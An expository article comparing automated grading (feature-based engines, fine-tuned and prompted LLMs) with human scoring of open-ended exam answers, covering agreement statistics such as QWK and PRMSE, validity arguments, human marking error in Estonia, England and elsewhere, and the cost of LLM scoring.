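# Trade-offs between automated LLM grading and human assessment in large-scale testing

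## How open-ended answers are scored by people and by machines

An open-ended answer is one that a student composes, from a single phrase to an essay, rather than chooses from given options. National exams, school achievement tests, university admission tests and surveys all collect such answers. For most of the history of testing, trained people have scored them. Researchers have built computer programs for the task since the 1960s, and several large American testing programmes now rely on them. Large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can score answers without anyone first collecting thousands of human-scored examples. An exam board that automates part of its scoring saves time and money and avoids some of the inconsistency of human judgement, but the automated system makes errors that are often harder to notice and harder to explain to a student.

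### Why tests ask for them

Multiple-choice questions dominate large tests because students can answer many of them in an hour and machines can score them without differences of opinion. Asking many questions lets the test sample the subject broadly and makes luck with the questions matter less. Livingston's *Constructed-Response Test Questions*, a 2009 article from the American testing organisation ETS, gives two reasons for using slower formats. First, some skills are too complex for multiple choice. A multiple-choice history test can show whether students recognise a correct statement about how events are related, but not whether they can write a well-reasoned essay about them. Second, a student who picks the right next step of a laboratory procedure from a list may be unable to name it unaided. Making the wrong options more tempting does not help, because it also misleads students who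 know the answer.

Livingston disputes the view of some testing specialists that multiple-choice and open-ended scores agree so closely that the cheaper format can replace the other. The agreement comes from single groups tested once, and it can hide differences between groups and changes over time. When men and women do equally well on multiple-choice questions, the women typically do better on the open-ended ones. Among schoolchildren, the tallest tend to be the strongest, but three months of physical training will increase their strength without affecting their height. Correlation has the same weakness as evidence when human scores are compared with machine scores.

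Open-ended questions take longer to answer, so a test can include fewer of them and a student's result depends more on which ones come up. Scoring them is slow, and two competent people can give the same answer different scores.

### How people score them

Testing programmes try to limit that disagreement with a rubric, a written set of rules for which qualities of an answer earn which score. An analytic rubric awards points for separate features, such as one point for identifying the relevant variables, one for the equation and one for solving it. With a holistic rubric, raters make a single judgement of the whole answer, and they need real student answers as examples of each score level. Analytic scoring tends to be more consistent between raters, but it suits only answers whose qualities can be judged separately.

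Many rubrics combine counting with judgment. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, describe one from Estonia with nine criteria, each worth 0 to 3 points. For spelling, the rater counts errors, which requires deciding whether two mistakes are of the same type. The rater must also decide whether a title is "captivating".

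Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) sets out how the state prepares questions and trains raters for STAAR, its school achievement tests. New questions first go through a field test that does not count towards anyone's result. A committee of educators then picks anchor answers that clearly exemplify each score, agrees on their scores and records the reasons. Raters study these anchors, practise on further answers and must pass a qualification set before they score live answers. In Massachusetts, raters also have to answer the question themselves, and they get two attempts at qualifying, according to *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, a page from the state's education department (DESE).

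Even trained raters disagree, so many programmes have two people score each answer independently. In Estonia's upper secondary exam, the grade is the mean of two blind scores, and a third rater steps in if they differ by more than 30%. That happened to 5.5% of 7,220 essays in 2023 and 8.5% of 7,672 in 2024. The ACT, an American admission test, adds the two scores if they differ by no more than one point on its six-point scale. If the gap is wider, a third reading replaces both. Both exams leave smaller disagreements unresolved and combine the two scores as they are.

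Double marking is far from universal. Williamson explains in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for the exam regulator Ofqual, that exam boards in England do not consider it feasible to have every script marked twice in the few weeks available. One person's mark usually stands unless a second person marks the script for a quality check or an enquiry after the results.

### The kinds of automated grader

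The simplest scoring program applies a fixed rule. If the answer to a chemistry question is "oxygen", examiners decide in advance which misspellings to accept and whether the chemical symbol counts, and the program matches each response against the accepted answers. Longer answers vary too much for this. The programs that score them all estimate the score a human rater would have given, but they use different methods.

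A feature-based engine measures features of each essay, such as its length or the variety of its vocabulary, and uses a statistical model to predict the human score from them. *CRASE5® for ACT Writing Technical Report* (Wood, Nam and Li, 2026) describes an engine of this kind in live use. The engine's developers computed 39 features for each of 8,862 human-scored essays on 16 questions, then fitted a regression model that combines many small decision trees. The model outputs a decimal such as 3.589, and the developers set the boundaries between whole scores so that the engine would award each score about as often as the first human rater did.

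Such an engine, in Livingston's words, "cannot actually read and understand the essay", but it bases its score on a short list of known features. If the model is a simple regression, an expert can follow exactly how the features produced the score. A model with many trees is harder to trace, but an expert can still inspect its inputs. The designers choose those inputs, and they have to decide whether to include essay length, which may bring the engine's scores closer to the human scores even if the test should not measure length.

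Neural networks learn their own representation of the text instead of relying on a hand-made list of features. The developer supplies human-scored answers, and the network adjusts its internal parameters until its output matches the scores. Early networks agreed with human raters better than feature-based engines did, especially on longer and more complex essays, according to *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026). Later developers started with a language model such as Google's BERT, which had already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text, and trained it further on scored essays (fine-tuning). Agreement improved, but the scores became harder to explain, because not even the designers can follow how millions of parameters combine to produce a 4 rather than a 3. A network trained on one set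 of essays also may not work on another. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) notes that large reviews keep finding problems with new essay questions and new groups of students.

The newest kind needs no training on scored answers. The operator puts the rubric and the student's answer into a prompt, the text instruction given to an LLM, and asks for a score. Karjus and colleagues did this with models from OpenAI and Google, which returned a short justification and a number for each Estonian essay. The number is part of the generated text, so a second program has to extract it. *Decision-Level Ordinal Modeling for Multimodal Essay Scoring with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result is therefore sensitive to the wording of the prompt and to the model's text-generation settings. The same answer can receive different scores on two runs, even at the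 setting meant to prevent this.

Unlike other neural networks, an LLM can give a written justification for its score, but as Williamson notes, the reasoning steps it reports need not be the process that produced its output. A plausible paragraph about weak argumentation may help a human reviewer find the passage in question, but it does not show why the LLM gave the answer a 2.

The table follows Williamson's comparison of the four kinds.

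| Kind of grader | Human-scored answers for training | Can an expert trace how a score arose? | Same answer, same score every time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based engine | Required | Yes | Yes |
| Neural network trained from scratch | Required | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuned LLM | Required for the fine-tuning | No | Not necessarily |
| Prompted LLM | None, or a few examples in the prompt | No | Not necessarily |

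The second column largely explains the interest in prompted LLMs. The Texas engine learned from roughly 3,000 hand-scored answers, according to *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, a leaflet from the regional education centre ESC13. English exam boards have no such answers to train on, because they write new questions for every session and almost never try them out beforehand. They would still need human-scored answers to find out how well a prompted model works, and Williamson cites recent research in which models trained for one essay question still tended to beat general-purpose ones. An engine trained on human scores can learn the raters' biases along with their standards, while a prompted LLM has whatever biases were in its general training text, which the exam board cannot inspect.

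### From Page to prompted models

Ellis Page, a former English teacher, started Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. The first trial used 272 essays by students in grades 8 to 12, each judged by at least four teachers (Lamoreaux, *Robo-Grader*). Page called the qualities that matter in writing, such as fluency and diction, "trins", and the countable features that correlate with them, such as text length and average word length, "proxes" (*Automated language essay scoring systems*). Feature-based engines still use proxes to estimate trins. ETS's e-rater and its commercial rivals later added more features, neural networks replaced the feature lists, and after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 researchers turned to prompting LLMs. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, counted studies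 of LLM essay scoring that reported agreement with human raters and found three from 2023, 31 from 2024, and 31 from the first eight months of 2025.

Much of this research draws on the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a 2012 competition sponsored by the Hewlett Foundation. Its organisers gathered 22,029 student texts in eight sets from six American states and released 60% of them, with their human scores, for training scoring software. Nine testing companies then scored a held-back portion, and an open contest for software developers followed. Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner, who analysed the companies' results, concluded that machines could produce scores similar to human ones, and newspapers reported this as a victory for the machines.

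Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, disputes that reading. Half of the eight sets were short answers about a text, which raters had scored for understanding, not writing. Shermis and Hamner also compared each human rater with the other, but each machine with a "resolved" score, which in four sets was the higher of the two human scores. A machine trained on such scores learns to round up when an essay falls between two levels, but an individual rater has no reason to. In those four sets, the human averages were 0.12 to 0.18 points below the resolved average; in the others, they matched it almost exactly.

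The objection to the design is sound, but it does not reverse the result. On one of the main statistics, the human raters still did better in two of the four affected sets, and Perelman describes the evidence that people were more reliable as inconclusive. ASAP is still a standard benchmark. Li and colleagues mention a review in which 14 of 29 studies of LLM scoring used it. Accuracy figures from ASAP therefore apply to short English texts written by American school students, and in half the sets they are weak evidence of how well a system judges essays.

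### Four ways to divide the work

Only people score the open-ended answers on Estonia's national exam and on the Spanish-language versions of the Texas tests, although an automated engine scores the English versions.

Machine scoring can be used to check human raters. A person and a machine each score every answer, and if their scores differ widely, the answer goes to another person. The machine's score may be used only to flag these differences, or it may also count towards the result. At ACT, the engine has supplied one of the two scores for some essays since October 2022, and Massachusetts combines one human and one machine score in the same way for its grade 10 essays. The rater does not see the machine's score, so cannot be influenced by it. This method saves money if a programme has two human raters per essay, because it can drop one of them. If a programme already uses only one, as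 in England, adding the machine improves quality control but costs more.

In some testing programs, a machine scores every answer first and people then check a selection. In Massachusetts, people re-read 10% of the essays from grades 3 to 8. Texas sends at least 25% of answers to human raters, including those the engine flags as unusual and those it scores with low confidence, often because they lie on the border between two scores. The human score then replaces the machine's. Williamson sees a fairness problem here, because students whose answers go to a person are in practice judged by slightly different criteria from the rest.

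Karjus and colleagues name PTE Academic, an English-language test, as an example of fully automated scoring. Ofqual's rules do not permit fully automated scoring for regulated qualifications in England.

### Measuring agreement

All of these arrangements except the first require a way to measure how closely the machine's scores match those of human raters. The usual method is to compare the machine's scores with reference scores for the same answers. A reference score is either one human rater's score or the average of several. Reference scores contain errors, so even a faultless grader would not match them perfectly. Four statistics for this comparison appear throughout the literature.

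- Exact agreement is the percentage of answers to which both give the same score. Many programmes add adjacent agreement, the percentage on which the two differ by one point.
- Mean absolute error is the average size of the difference, in points, regardless of its direction.
- Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together. It takes no account of whether they are equal.
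- Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) compares the disagreement found with the disagreement that chance would produce, and it penalises each difference by its square, so that a two-point miss weighs four times as much as a one-point miss. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose a human rater and a machine score the same five essays.

| | Essay A | Essay B | Essay C | Essay D | Essay E |
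|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Machine score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The machine scores every essay one point below the human score. Exact agreement is therefore 0 and the mean absolute error is 1 point. The correlation is still 1, because the machine puts the essays in the same order as the human does, with the same gaps between scores. QWK compares the average squared difference between the paired scores, which is 1, with the average expected by chance. Pairing every human score with every machine score gives 25 pairs with an average squared difference of 5, so QWK is 1 − 1/5 = 0.80.

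That figure would be considered good, since Wood and colleagues cite an industry standard of 0.70 for live use. Yet every machine score in the example is wrong, and if the pass mark is 3, the student who wrote essay C fails because of the machine. Agreement looks even higher when adjacent scores are counted along with exact matches. The machine in the example would then reach 100%. New Zealand's qualifications authority, NZQA (2025), reported a combined figure of 99.3% for its automated text scoring.

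QWK also depends on the length of the scale. Suppose a human rater gives ten essays the scores 1 through 10, and the machine again scores each one point lower. The error in each score is the same as before, but the disagreement expected by chance rises from 5 to 17.5, and QWK rises to 0.94. Perelman makes the same point about ASAP, whose scales ran from four levels in some sets to more than thirty in another. Comparing QWK values between tests with different scales is therefore risky. Li and colleagues collected 65 studies, mostly of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which have long been superseded. The studies reported values from 0.00 to 0.97.

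A more useful test compares the machine's agreement with a human rater to the agreement between two human raters on the same answers. On 5,128 essays not used in training, ACT's two human raters gave the same score for ideas and analysis 68.0% of the time (QWK 0.83). The engine matched the first rater slightly more often, 71.1% of the time (QWK 0.85).

Results for individual essay questions were less consistent. Wood and colleagues also calculated the difference between the average human and average machine score, divided by the spread of the scores, and treated anything above 0.15 as too large. This measure detects a constant shift like the one in the five-essay example, where the value is above 0.6. Across 11 essay questions with four scores each, only one of the 44 QWK values was below 0.70, but ten of the 44 differences exceeded 0.15. On one question, the engine's scores for ideas and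 analysis had a QWK of 0.80, as in the example, and a difference of 0.27. If the engine performs badly on a question in live use, ACT can return to using at least two human raters for that question.

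## Deciding what the score must show before choosing a grader

Agreement statistics measure how closely a machine's scores match those of human raters, but an exam board also needs to know whether the scores justify the decisions and claims based on them, such as admitting a student to university or announcing that a country's pupils write better than before. Testing specialists call this validity, the degree to which evidence supports the meaning and use that people give to a score. The same scores can be good enough for one use and unfit for another, so the board has to decide how it will use them before it compares graders.

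### From the answer to the decision

Suppose a history exam asks for an essay, a grader awards it 14 points out of 20, and a university admits the student. The admission rests on a chain of claims, any of which can fail while the others hold. Williamson uses a version that Shaw and Crisp designed for conventional exams. The table follows its five steps and adds a way a machine could break each one.

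| Step | Claim | How a machine can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Question to answer | The question leads students to show the skill | Students write for the machine instead of a reader |
| Answer to score | The score reflects the quality of the answer | The grader overlooks a good argument |
| Score to similar questions | The student would do about as well on other questions | The grader is accurate on one question and harsh on the next |
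| Score to wider ability | The score indicates what the student can do outside the exam | The scores match coursework and other tests less well than human scores did |
| Ability to decision | The result leads to the right decision | A small shift in all scores pushes students below the pass mark |

Agreement with human raters is mainly evidence for the second step. It can mislead boards about the first step, because they usually test a grader on answers that students wrote for human raters. Students who know that a machine will score them may put their effort into whatever it can detect, so the earlier agreement figures would no longer apply. Williamson cites a warning that researchers have largely ignored this mismatch.

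### Leaving something out, letting something in

The knowledge or skill that a test sets out to measure is its construct. Scores can misrepresent it in two classic ways.

Construct under-representation means that the score leaves out part of what the test is meant to measure. A history rubric may reward students for weighing causes against each other, while the grader's scores depend only on organisation, vocabulary and grammar. A fluent essay whose evidence contradicts its conclusion then scores too high. An LLM could also ignore part of the answer itself. Williamson points out that, without further investigation, an exam board could not know whether a model had based its score on only the first half of an answer.

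Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ because of something the test should not measure. Two students correctly explain why ice floats, but one misspells "density". If the rubric ignores spelling but the grader deducts a point for it, the difference between their scores doesn't reflect their understanding of science. Length and writing style can influence LLM graders in the same way.

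Human raters make both mistakes, but each rater makes them differently and scores only some of the answers, whereas an automated grader can repeat the same mistake across an entire year group.

High agreement with human raters can conceal either failure. Students who argue well also tend to write correct, varied sentences, so a grader that responds only to the sentences will rank most essays much as human raters do. But it will score a student who argues well in clumsy English too low. The two qualities can also become less correlated once teachers start to train one of them, as with height and strength in Livingston's example.

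### What relation to human scoring the board claims

A working paper that Ofqual (2026) published to encourage discussion asks boards to be precise about how the machine's scores relate to human ones. It takes four possible relations from David Williamson, a researcher at ETS, and each requires different evidence.

- **Prediction.** The machine estimates the score a human rater would have given, by whatever method works. Agreement on new answers supports this claim, but the board also has to show that the human scores are valid.
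- **Replication.** The machine does what human raters do, including what they do badly. The board would need evidence that both respond to the same qualities in an answer. Few programmes want this, because it preserves the inconsistency they hope to remove.
- **Complement.** The machine measures some parts of the construct better than people do, and other parts worse. The board has to show which parts each covers and that the combined score is better than a human score alone.
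- **Improvement.** The machine measures the construct better than people do. Agreement cannot establish this, since a machine that avoided the raters' mistakes would disagree with them. The board needs independent evidence, such as coursework or the same students' results on a second essay.

A board that presents only agreement figures has argued only that the grader predicts human scores. ETS's guidance on scoring, which Williamson cites, states that agreement should not be the only evidence, because human raters may disagree with a machine for different reasons than they disagree with each other. A difference between two human raters reflects their individual judgements, but a difference between a machine and a rater may also reflect a pattern, such as extra harshness towards weak grammar, that affects every student who writes that way. A human-machine pair can therefore have the same QWK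 as two human raters while treating some students much less fairly.

The evidence also has to come from the qualification in question. A grader that works for one subject, type of question and group of students may fail with another, and Williamson concludes that research so far does not support a general case for AI marking in high-stakes qualifications. It is less clear how specific the evidence must be. Schneider and colleagues, whom she cites, want a check on the actual questions of every exam. People would then have to score new answers each time, which they admit takes away much of the benefit. Williamson allows a less demanding argument, in which earlier results count in the grader's favour if it has performed steadily across many questions of one type and experts can explain why it should also handle a new one. English-language tests that reuse similar tasks can build such a record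 much more easily than English school exams.

Researchers disagree about the need for explanations more than boards disagree about the need for evidence. Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics hold AI to an unfair standard, because human reasoning is hardly more transparent. Maclure replies that this compares the machine with a person working alone, whereas institutions surround people's decisions with procedures that limit their errors. Williamson applies this reply to exams, where raters work within a system of training, common standards and monitoring. The argument is a good one, but it rests on that system rather than on how raters think, so it does not rule out a machine that works under equally strong checks. Those checks would have to look for different errors from the ones rater training was designed to prevent.

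### The extra evidence for a generative model

Training links a feature-based engine to human scores. A prompted LLM lacks that link, so *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024) adds several requirements to the usual list.

They want developers to justify their choice of model in writing, based on trials of several models. The developers should keep the wording of the prompt and the results of any alternatives they tried, because small changes, even in the order of tasks, can alter the scores. If they fine-tune the model, they should record which answers they used and who gave them. Training a grader for an English test only on answers by Spanish speakers could bias it against students with other first languages.

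The board should also score the same answers repeatedly over time and work out how far the variation lowers the reliability of the results it reports. Subject experts should read answers at every score level, along with odd cases such as off-topic essays and copies of the question, and judge whether the scores make sense. They can compare the model's stated reasons with the annotated examples that many programmes already use to train raters. For fairness, the list includes the usual comparisons between groups of students, plus published fairness measures for the model and a report on its original training data.

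A board can do only some of this. To score answers repeatedly, it needs just the answers and access to the model, but it must start again whenever the supplier changes the model. It has little access to the training data of commercial models, and a sensible explanation from the model is only weak evidence that a score is right.

Casabianca and colleagues applied their list to scores from GPT-4. According to Williamson, they judged the evidence too weak to report those scores to students without adding human ratings or scores from ETS's e-rater engine. They wanted a larger sample of human scores for comparison and better data on reproducibility. Newer models have long outperformed GPT-4, but a board that switches to one still has to collect both kinds of data. The researchers warn that this work is slow and expensive, so an off-the-shelf model may save less than you would expect from its price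 per essay.

### How much error each use can bear

**Classroom feedback** can be useful even when many individual scores are wrong, because the teacher knows the student's other work and can correct a mistake the next day. But people must feel free to disagree with the tool. AcaWriter, a classroom writing tool, displays a notice that it "does not really understand your writing the way people do" and that students may reject its comments. Consistent errors do more harm, because students learn to pad their sentences if a tool praises padding in every assignment. Among the studies that Williamson reviews, Henkel and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched expert raters on short answers and considered it useful for low-stakes tasks. Tate and colleagues advised against using AI for high-stakes results.

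Large random errors do little harm in a national survey that reports only group averages. Suppose the grader's errors on single answers are typically one point in either direction. Across 2,500 students, these errors mostly cancel out, and the average is typically off by only 0.02 points. If the grader also scores every answer 0.2 points too low, that error remains 0.2 however many students take part. A constant shift like this does little damage to comparisons. But if the grader is harsher in one language than in another, or a new version of the model is more lenient than the one used three years earlier, the survey would report a difference between countries, or a rise in standards, that came from the grader. If scores bunch in the middle, the gap between strong and weak groups will also look smaller than it is.

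**An exam that decides a student's future** has neither safeguard. Averaging over four answers per student reduces the same random errors only to about half a point, which can fail a student close to the pass mark. A constant shift moves everyone near the mark in the same direction. Errors that fall mainly on one group are worse still, even if the overall average is correct. The board must also be able to justify an individual score to a student who challenges it, more than in the other two uses.

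How much supporting evidence a machine grader needs depends on how much its score counts, as well as on the importance of the exam. A machine that only checks a human rater needs less than one that supplies the sole score, which Ofqual's rules don't allow. An error also does less damage when it affects only a small part of the test. In an English test for American schoolchildren, one picture description counted for 2 of 43 points, so even completely misjudging it would change the total by less than 5% of the available points. When a test consists of a single essay, any grading error carries over in full to the result.

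### Setting the thresholds before testing

Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, supplied the acceptance rules that many programmes still use. They wrote them for machine scores that complement human scores in high-stakes tests. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, restate the three main ones:

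- The QWK or correlation between machine and human scores is at least 0.70.
- Machine-human agreement falls less than 0.10 below the agreement between two human raters.
- The average machine and human scores differ by less than 0.15 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average).

The 0.70 threshold comes from squaring the correlation, which gives 0.49, so the machine accounts for roughly half the variation in human scores. Students' interests give no reason to treat half as the right amount, and the other two rules catch faults that the first misses. The machine in the five-essay example, which scored every essay one point too low, passes the first rule with a QWK of 0.80 but fails the third. A machine with a QWK of 0.72 also passes the first rule, but it fails the second if two human raters reach 0.90. The framework also calls for repeating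 the main comparisons within groups of students and, as Williamson notes, suggests that a machine acting as sole marker may need stricter limits.

A board should write down its rules before it sees any results, because afterwards it can usually find a statistic that favours the decision it wanted. If it chose between QWK and the difference in averages after the test, it could report that the ACT's engine succeeded almost completely or that it failed in almost a quarter of the comparisons.

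The method of combining human ratings can decide whether an automated grader passes. Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena (2023), in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, trained scoring models on the ASAP essays and combined the two human ratings in three ways. For one essay question, a simple regression model reached a QWK of 0.67 against the higher rating and 0.66 against the average, both of which fail. Against the sum of the same two ratings, which gives a longer scale, it reached 0.74, which passes. The plan therefore has to specify how to combine ratings, which groups to compare and what happens to a question that fails, as well as the thresholds. The thresholds need not be the 2012 figures, since ETS's later guidance holds that no single threshold suits every test and that each programme must justify its own.

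The main criticism of the 2012 rules is that they compare machine scores with human scores that contain errors. Uto (2026) shows that these errors limit the QWK any machine can reach, and that the limit differs between sets of essays. Suppose the scores of two equally strict raters correlate at only 0.45. A perfect machine, which gave each answer the average score it would get from countless such raters, would reach a QWK of about 0.62 against either of the two. It would fail the first rule despite being more accurate than both raters. A board whose raters agree this poorly should improve its human scoring before it judges any machine.

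Casabianca and colleagues examine a statistic that allows for rater error, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE). It treats the average over countless raters as the answer's true score:

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared difference between machine score and true score) ÷ (variance of the true scores)

A PRMSE of 1 means the machine predicts true scores perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than giving every answer the average score. Nobody can observe true scores, so analysts estimate the raters' errors from the disagreement between two raters and subtract that estimate from the squared difference between machine and human scores. On the picture description in the English test, the two raters' scores correlated at 0.82, yet the engine's PRMSE was 0.986. Nearly all of the engine's disagreement with the raters was therefore due to the raters' own errors.

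The same researchers mention another item with a QWK of 0.86 and almost no difference in averages, but a PRMSE of only 0.25. This item is weaker evidence against the old rules than it seems, because if both statistics came from the same scores, with a QWK of 0.86 and equal averages, the PRMSE would have to be above 0.4. Rounding or a difference in samples probably explains part of the gap.

PRMSE requires two human ratings for at least some answers, and the field has no accepted threshold for it. It also can't detect biases that all the raters share. If they all overvalue long essays, the true score includes that preference, and a grader with the same preference can still reach a PRMSE of 1.

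## Measuring the human baseline and what automation would gain

Before a board compares a machine with human raters, it has to find out how well its own raters score. A machine may improve the results if those raters often disagree, but if they rarely do, it can mainly save time and money.

### How human scoring goes wrong

Some raters are more severe than others, giving lower scores to the same answers. In Estonia's upper secondary exam, raters place an essay on a level from 1 to 5 for content, language accuracy, style and structure. The content level is multiplied by five, accuracy by four, style by two and structure by one, for a maximum of 60 points. A rater who is one level too strict on all four therefore takes off 12 points. The second rater's score halves the loss to six points. If the exam's 30% limit for a third review refers to the maximum score, the two scores would have to differ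 by more than 18 points to trigger one.

The halo effect is harder to detect. A rater who likes a fluent opening may score the argument and even the punctuation too generously, so the separate scores all reflect one impression. Adding a second rater will not correct this if both like the same opening.

Raters also get tired, and their standard can drift during a session or over several weeks. In The Irish Times' *Non-teachers correcting papers puts ‘integrity’ of State exams at risk*, one Irish examiner described nights of marking until 4am and a supervisor "screaming for the next 100 papers". A teacher who had marked Scottish exams for more than a decade told the education magazine Tes that feedback during marking often contradicted the standard set at the first meeting. These accounts show that such problems occur, but not how often.

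English exam boards check examiners' marking with seeds, which are answers that senior examiners have already marked. *Marking consistency metrics*, a 2018 study for Ofqual by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, describes the procedure. Software mixes the seeds into each examiner's work, where they typically make up about 5% of the answers, and the examiner can't tell which they are. If the examiner's marks differ too much from the senior examiners' marks, the board may give the examiner guidance, retrain them or stop them from marking. For long answers, some boards also have two examiners mark a random sample independently.

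### Third reviews and appeals in Estonia

Estonia's exam agency gave Karjus and colleagues its records for two years. Essays went to a third review when two trained raters disagreed by more than 30%, which happened with about 400 essays (5.5%) in 2023 and about 650 (8.5%) in 2024. Ten essays went to a fourth rater in 2023 and seven in 2024. The records leave out smaller disagreements and any mistakes that both raters made.

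Estonian students appealed 69 results in 2023, and 51% of the appeals raised the score. In 2024, 60% of 96 appeals did. These rates can't be generalized to all essays, because the roughly 1% of students who appealed had a reason to, and students whose raters were too generous don't appeal.

Suppose 1,000 students take an exam, and 200 receive scores that are too low, 200 receive scores that are too high and 600 receive correct scores. Twenty of the students whose scores are too low appeal, along with ten whose scores are correct. If the reviewers make no mistakes, two thirds of the appeals succeed, although only a fifth of all scores were too low and the average score was right. Real reviewers make mistakes, so a higher score on appeal does not prove that the original score was wrong.

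Fees also affect who appeals. Ireland charges €40 per school-leaving subject, according to The Echo's *Teachers share €67m pay-pot from correcting State exams in 2024*. In England, a review of one paper cost between £43.50 and £67.75 in summer 2026, depending on the exam board, according to *Review of Marking 2026*, a price list from St Bede's school. Tes reported that the share of English grades that students challenged fell from 5.1% to 4.6% in 2025. That fall could be due to better marking, tighter school budgets or something else, so a board has to rescore a random sample to find its error rate.

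### How often English students receive the "definitive" grade

England's seeds come closer to such a sample, because examiners mark them whether or not anyone complains. Rhead and colleagues collected 16.4 million marks from the summer exams of 2017, nearly all of them on seeds, and compared each with the "definitive" mark set by senior examiners. They calculated the mean and variance of the differences for each question, then added these up across each qualification. They used the totals to estimate how likely a student with a given mark was to receive the grade that the definitive marks would have produced, and averaged this probability over the marks that students had received.

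The result ranged from 0.96 for one mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. The probability of being within one grade was above 0.95 in every qualification. Mathematics questions usually have a correct answer and carry few marks, while two examiners can justify giving the same English essay different marks.

The first version of these figures, from 2016, covered only single papers. The average probability was about 95% in French, about 85% in physics and just over 50% in English literature, according to Tes' *Markers disagree with ‘correct’ grades on half of English literature exam papers*. Figures for whole qualifications tend to be higher, because a harsh mark on one paper and a generous mark on another partly cancel out.

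The probability of receiving the right grade also depends on how far apart the grade boundaries are, so a low probability does not always mean poor marking. Suppose marking errors are typically three marks in either direction and each grade covers ten marks. A student in the middle of a grade receives the right one about 90% of the time, and a student exactly on a boundary about half the time. If each grade covers only five marks, the student in the middle receives the right one about 60% of the time, although the examiners are no less accurate.

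The think tank HEPI summarised the study in the title of its article *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?* "Wrong" here means different from the grade that the senior examiners' marks would give. Rhead and colleagues call this a relatively strict test, because the exam boards record only one mark as definitive even when others would be legitimate. Only 198,000 of the 16.4 million marks came from double marking, and nobody compared two complete sets of marks for the same student, although HEPI describes the data as a very large number of exams that two people had marked blind. The probabilities come from a statistical model of errors on separate questions.

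That model assumes that errors on different questions are unrelated, which is reasonable when different people mark them, as they usually do in England. If one examiner marks the whole script, someone who is severe on the first question is likely to be severe on the rest. On four questions with a typical error of two marks each, unrelated errors add up to a typical total error of four marks, but an examiner who is off by two marks in the same direction each time is off by eight. The choice of seeds also matters, because easy seeds, or ones that examiners remember, make the marking look more consistent than it is, and unusually difficult ones make it look less consistent.

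The data are now nine years old. Agreement on six-mark questions barely changed between 2013 and 2017 and was similar to the 46% to 75% exact agreement found in studies from other countries. Ofqual still cited its consistency research in a 2025 reply to a member of parliament. An opinion article in FE News criticises Ofqual for not publishing the figures regularly.

### What a machine could do better

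The first argument for automation is a shortage of examiners. Ireland raised its rates in 2023 because it urgently needed examiners, offering between €7,721 and €10,844 before tax for 26 days of full-time work on the school-leaving exam, according to The Irish Times' *Teachers to be paid up to €10,000 to mark Leaving Cert scripts* (2023). In a survey commissioned by SQA, Scotland's exam authority, 66% of markers considered the pay too low, according to Tes' *Pay 'most significant concern' for exam markers, SQA report finds* (2025), and 57% named workload as a drawback, according to SQA.

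An LLM can score thousands of essays in parallel and finish a national cohort in hours. This works only if the answers exist as digital text, and Estonia does not plan to move its basic school exam to computers until 2027. Students also have to wait for any remaining human checks. If far fewer teachers mark, fewer learn to apply the standard, a loss of expertise that Williamson lists among the risks.

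Consistency may be a stronger argument for automated grading than speed. The same model grades every essay with the same instructions, from the first of the day to the last. Any systematic severity is also easier to correct. An exam board with 500 human raters must estimate 500 different standards, often from a handful of seeds each. With one automated grader, it can estimate a single shift from a few hundred anchor answers and adjust everyone's score.

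This works only if the shift is about the same for all kinds of answers and the board checks for it. GPT-4.1 scored Estonia's grade 12 trial essays almost 5 points out of 27 higher than the human raters did, and nobody would have noticed without a comparison. An LLM's scores can also vary from run to run, so the board may have to average several runs.

Machine scoring also makes it practical to rescore a whole cohort. If a board discovers after the exam that its rubric penalised a legitimate reading of the question, human raters would have to rescore every response at full cost, while an LLM could apply the corrected rubric overnight. Researchers who want to know whether writing has improved since 2020 could score the old and new essays with the same version of an LLM grader, so that they don't mistake a change in raters' standards for a change in students' writing.

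A grader can stay frozen only while its model version remains available. Karjus and colleagues recorded dated versions, such as GPT-4.1 of 14 April 2025, so others can identify the model they used, but the supplier decides how long to offer it. A board can instead keep a copy of a model whose weights are public, along with the exact prompt and settings, and run it on its own computers. At the time of the Estonian trial, few such models could handle Estonian well, and running them takes powerful hardware. Karjus and colleagues still consider a locally monitored, controlled model preferable for real exams. Freezing a grader also preserves its mistakes. If students learn to write in a style that it overrates, scores will rise even if their writing has not improved.

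The last advantage is more detailed feedback. Estonian students currently see a single number, because written feedback on thousands of essays would take raters too long. The LLMs in the trial scored nine criteria separately, from the use of sources to punctuation, which could show a student what to practise. The researchers submitted each essay nine times so that the score for one criterion could not influence the next. But the model still read the whole essay each time, so a good general impression could raise all nine scores, as it can with a human rater. Before a board reports subscores, it should check that the LLM's punctuation scores track the raters' punctuation scores more closely than their argument scores. A score from 0 to 3 on one criterion is also less reliable than the total, so it may be good enough for advice but not for a decision.

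### What an essay costs

Karjus and colleagues paid about $20 to score 781 grade 9 essays with GPT-4.1, or 2.6 cents an essay. The model processed each essay nine times, using 9.1 million tokens in total, the word fragments that suppliers charge for. The essays made up about 40% of these tokens, and the rubric and instructions, repeated 7,029 times, made up the rest. The same job would have cost around $12 with GPT-5.1, or half that with slower batch processing.

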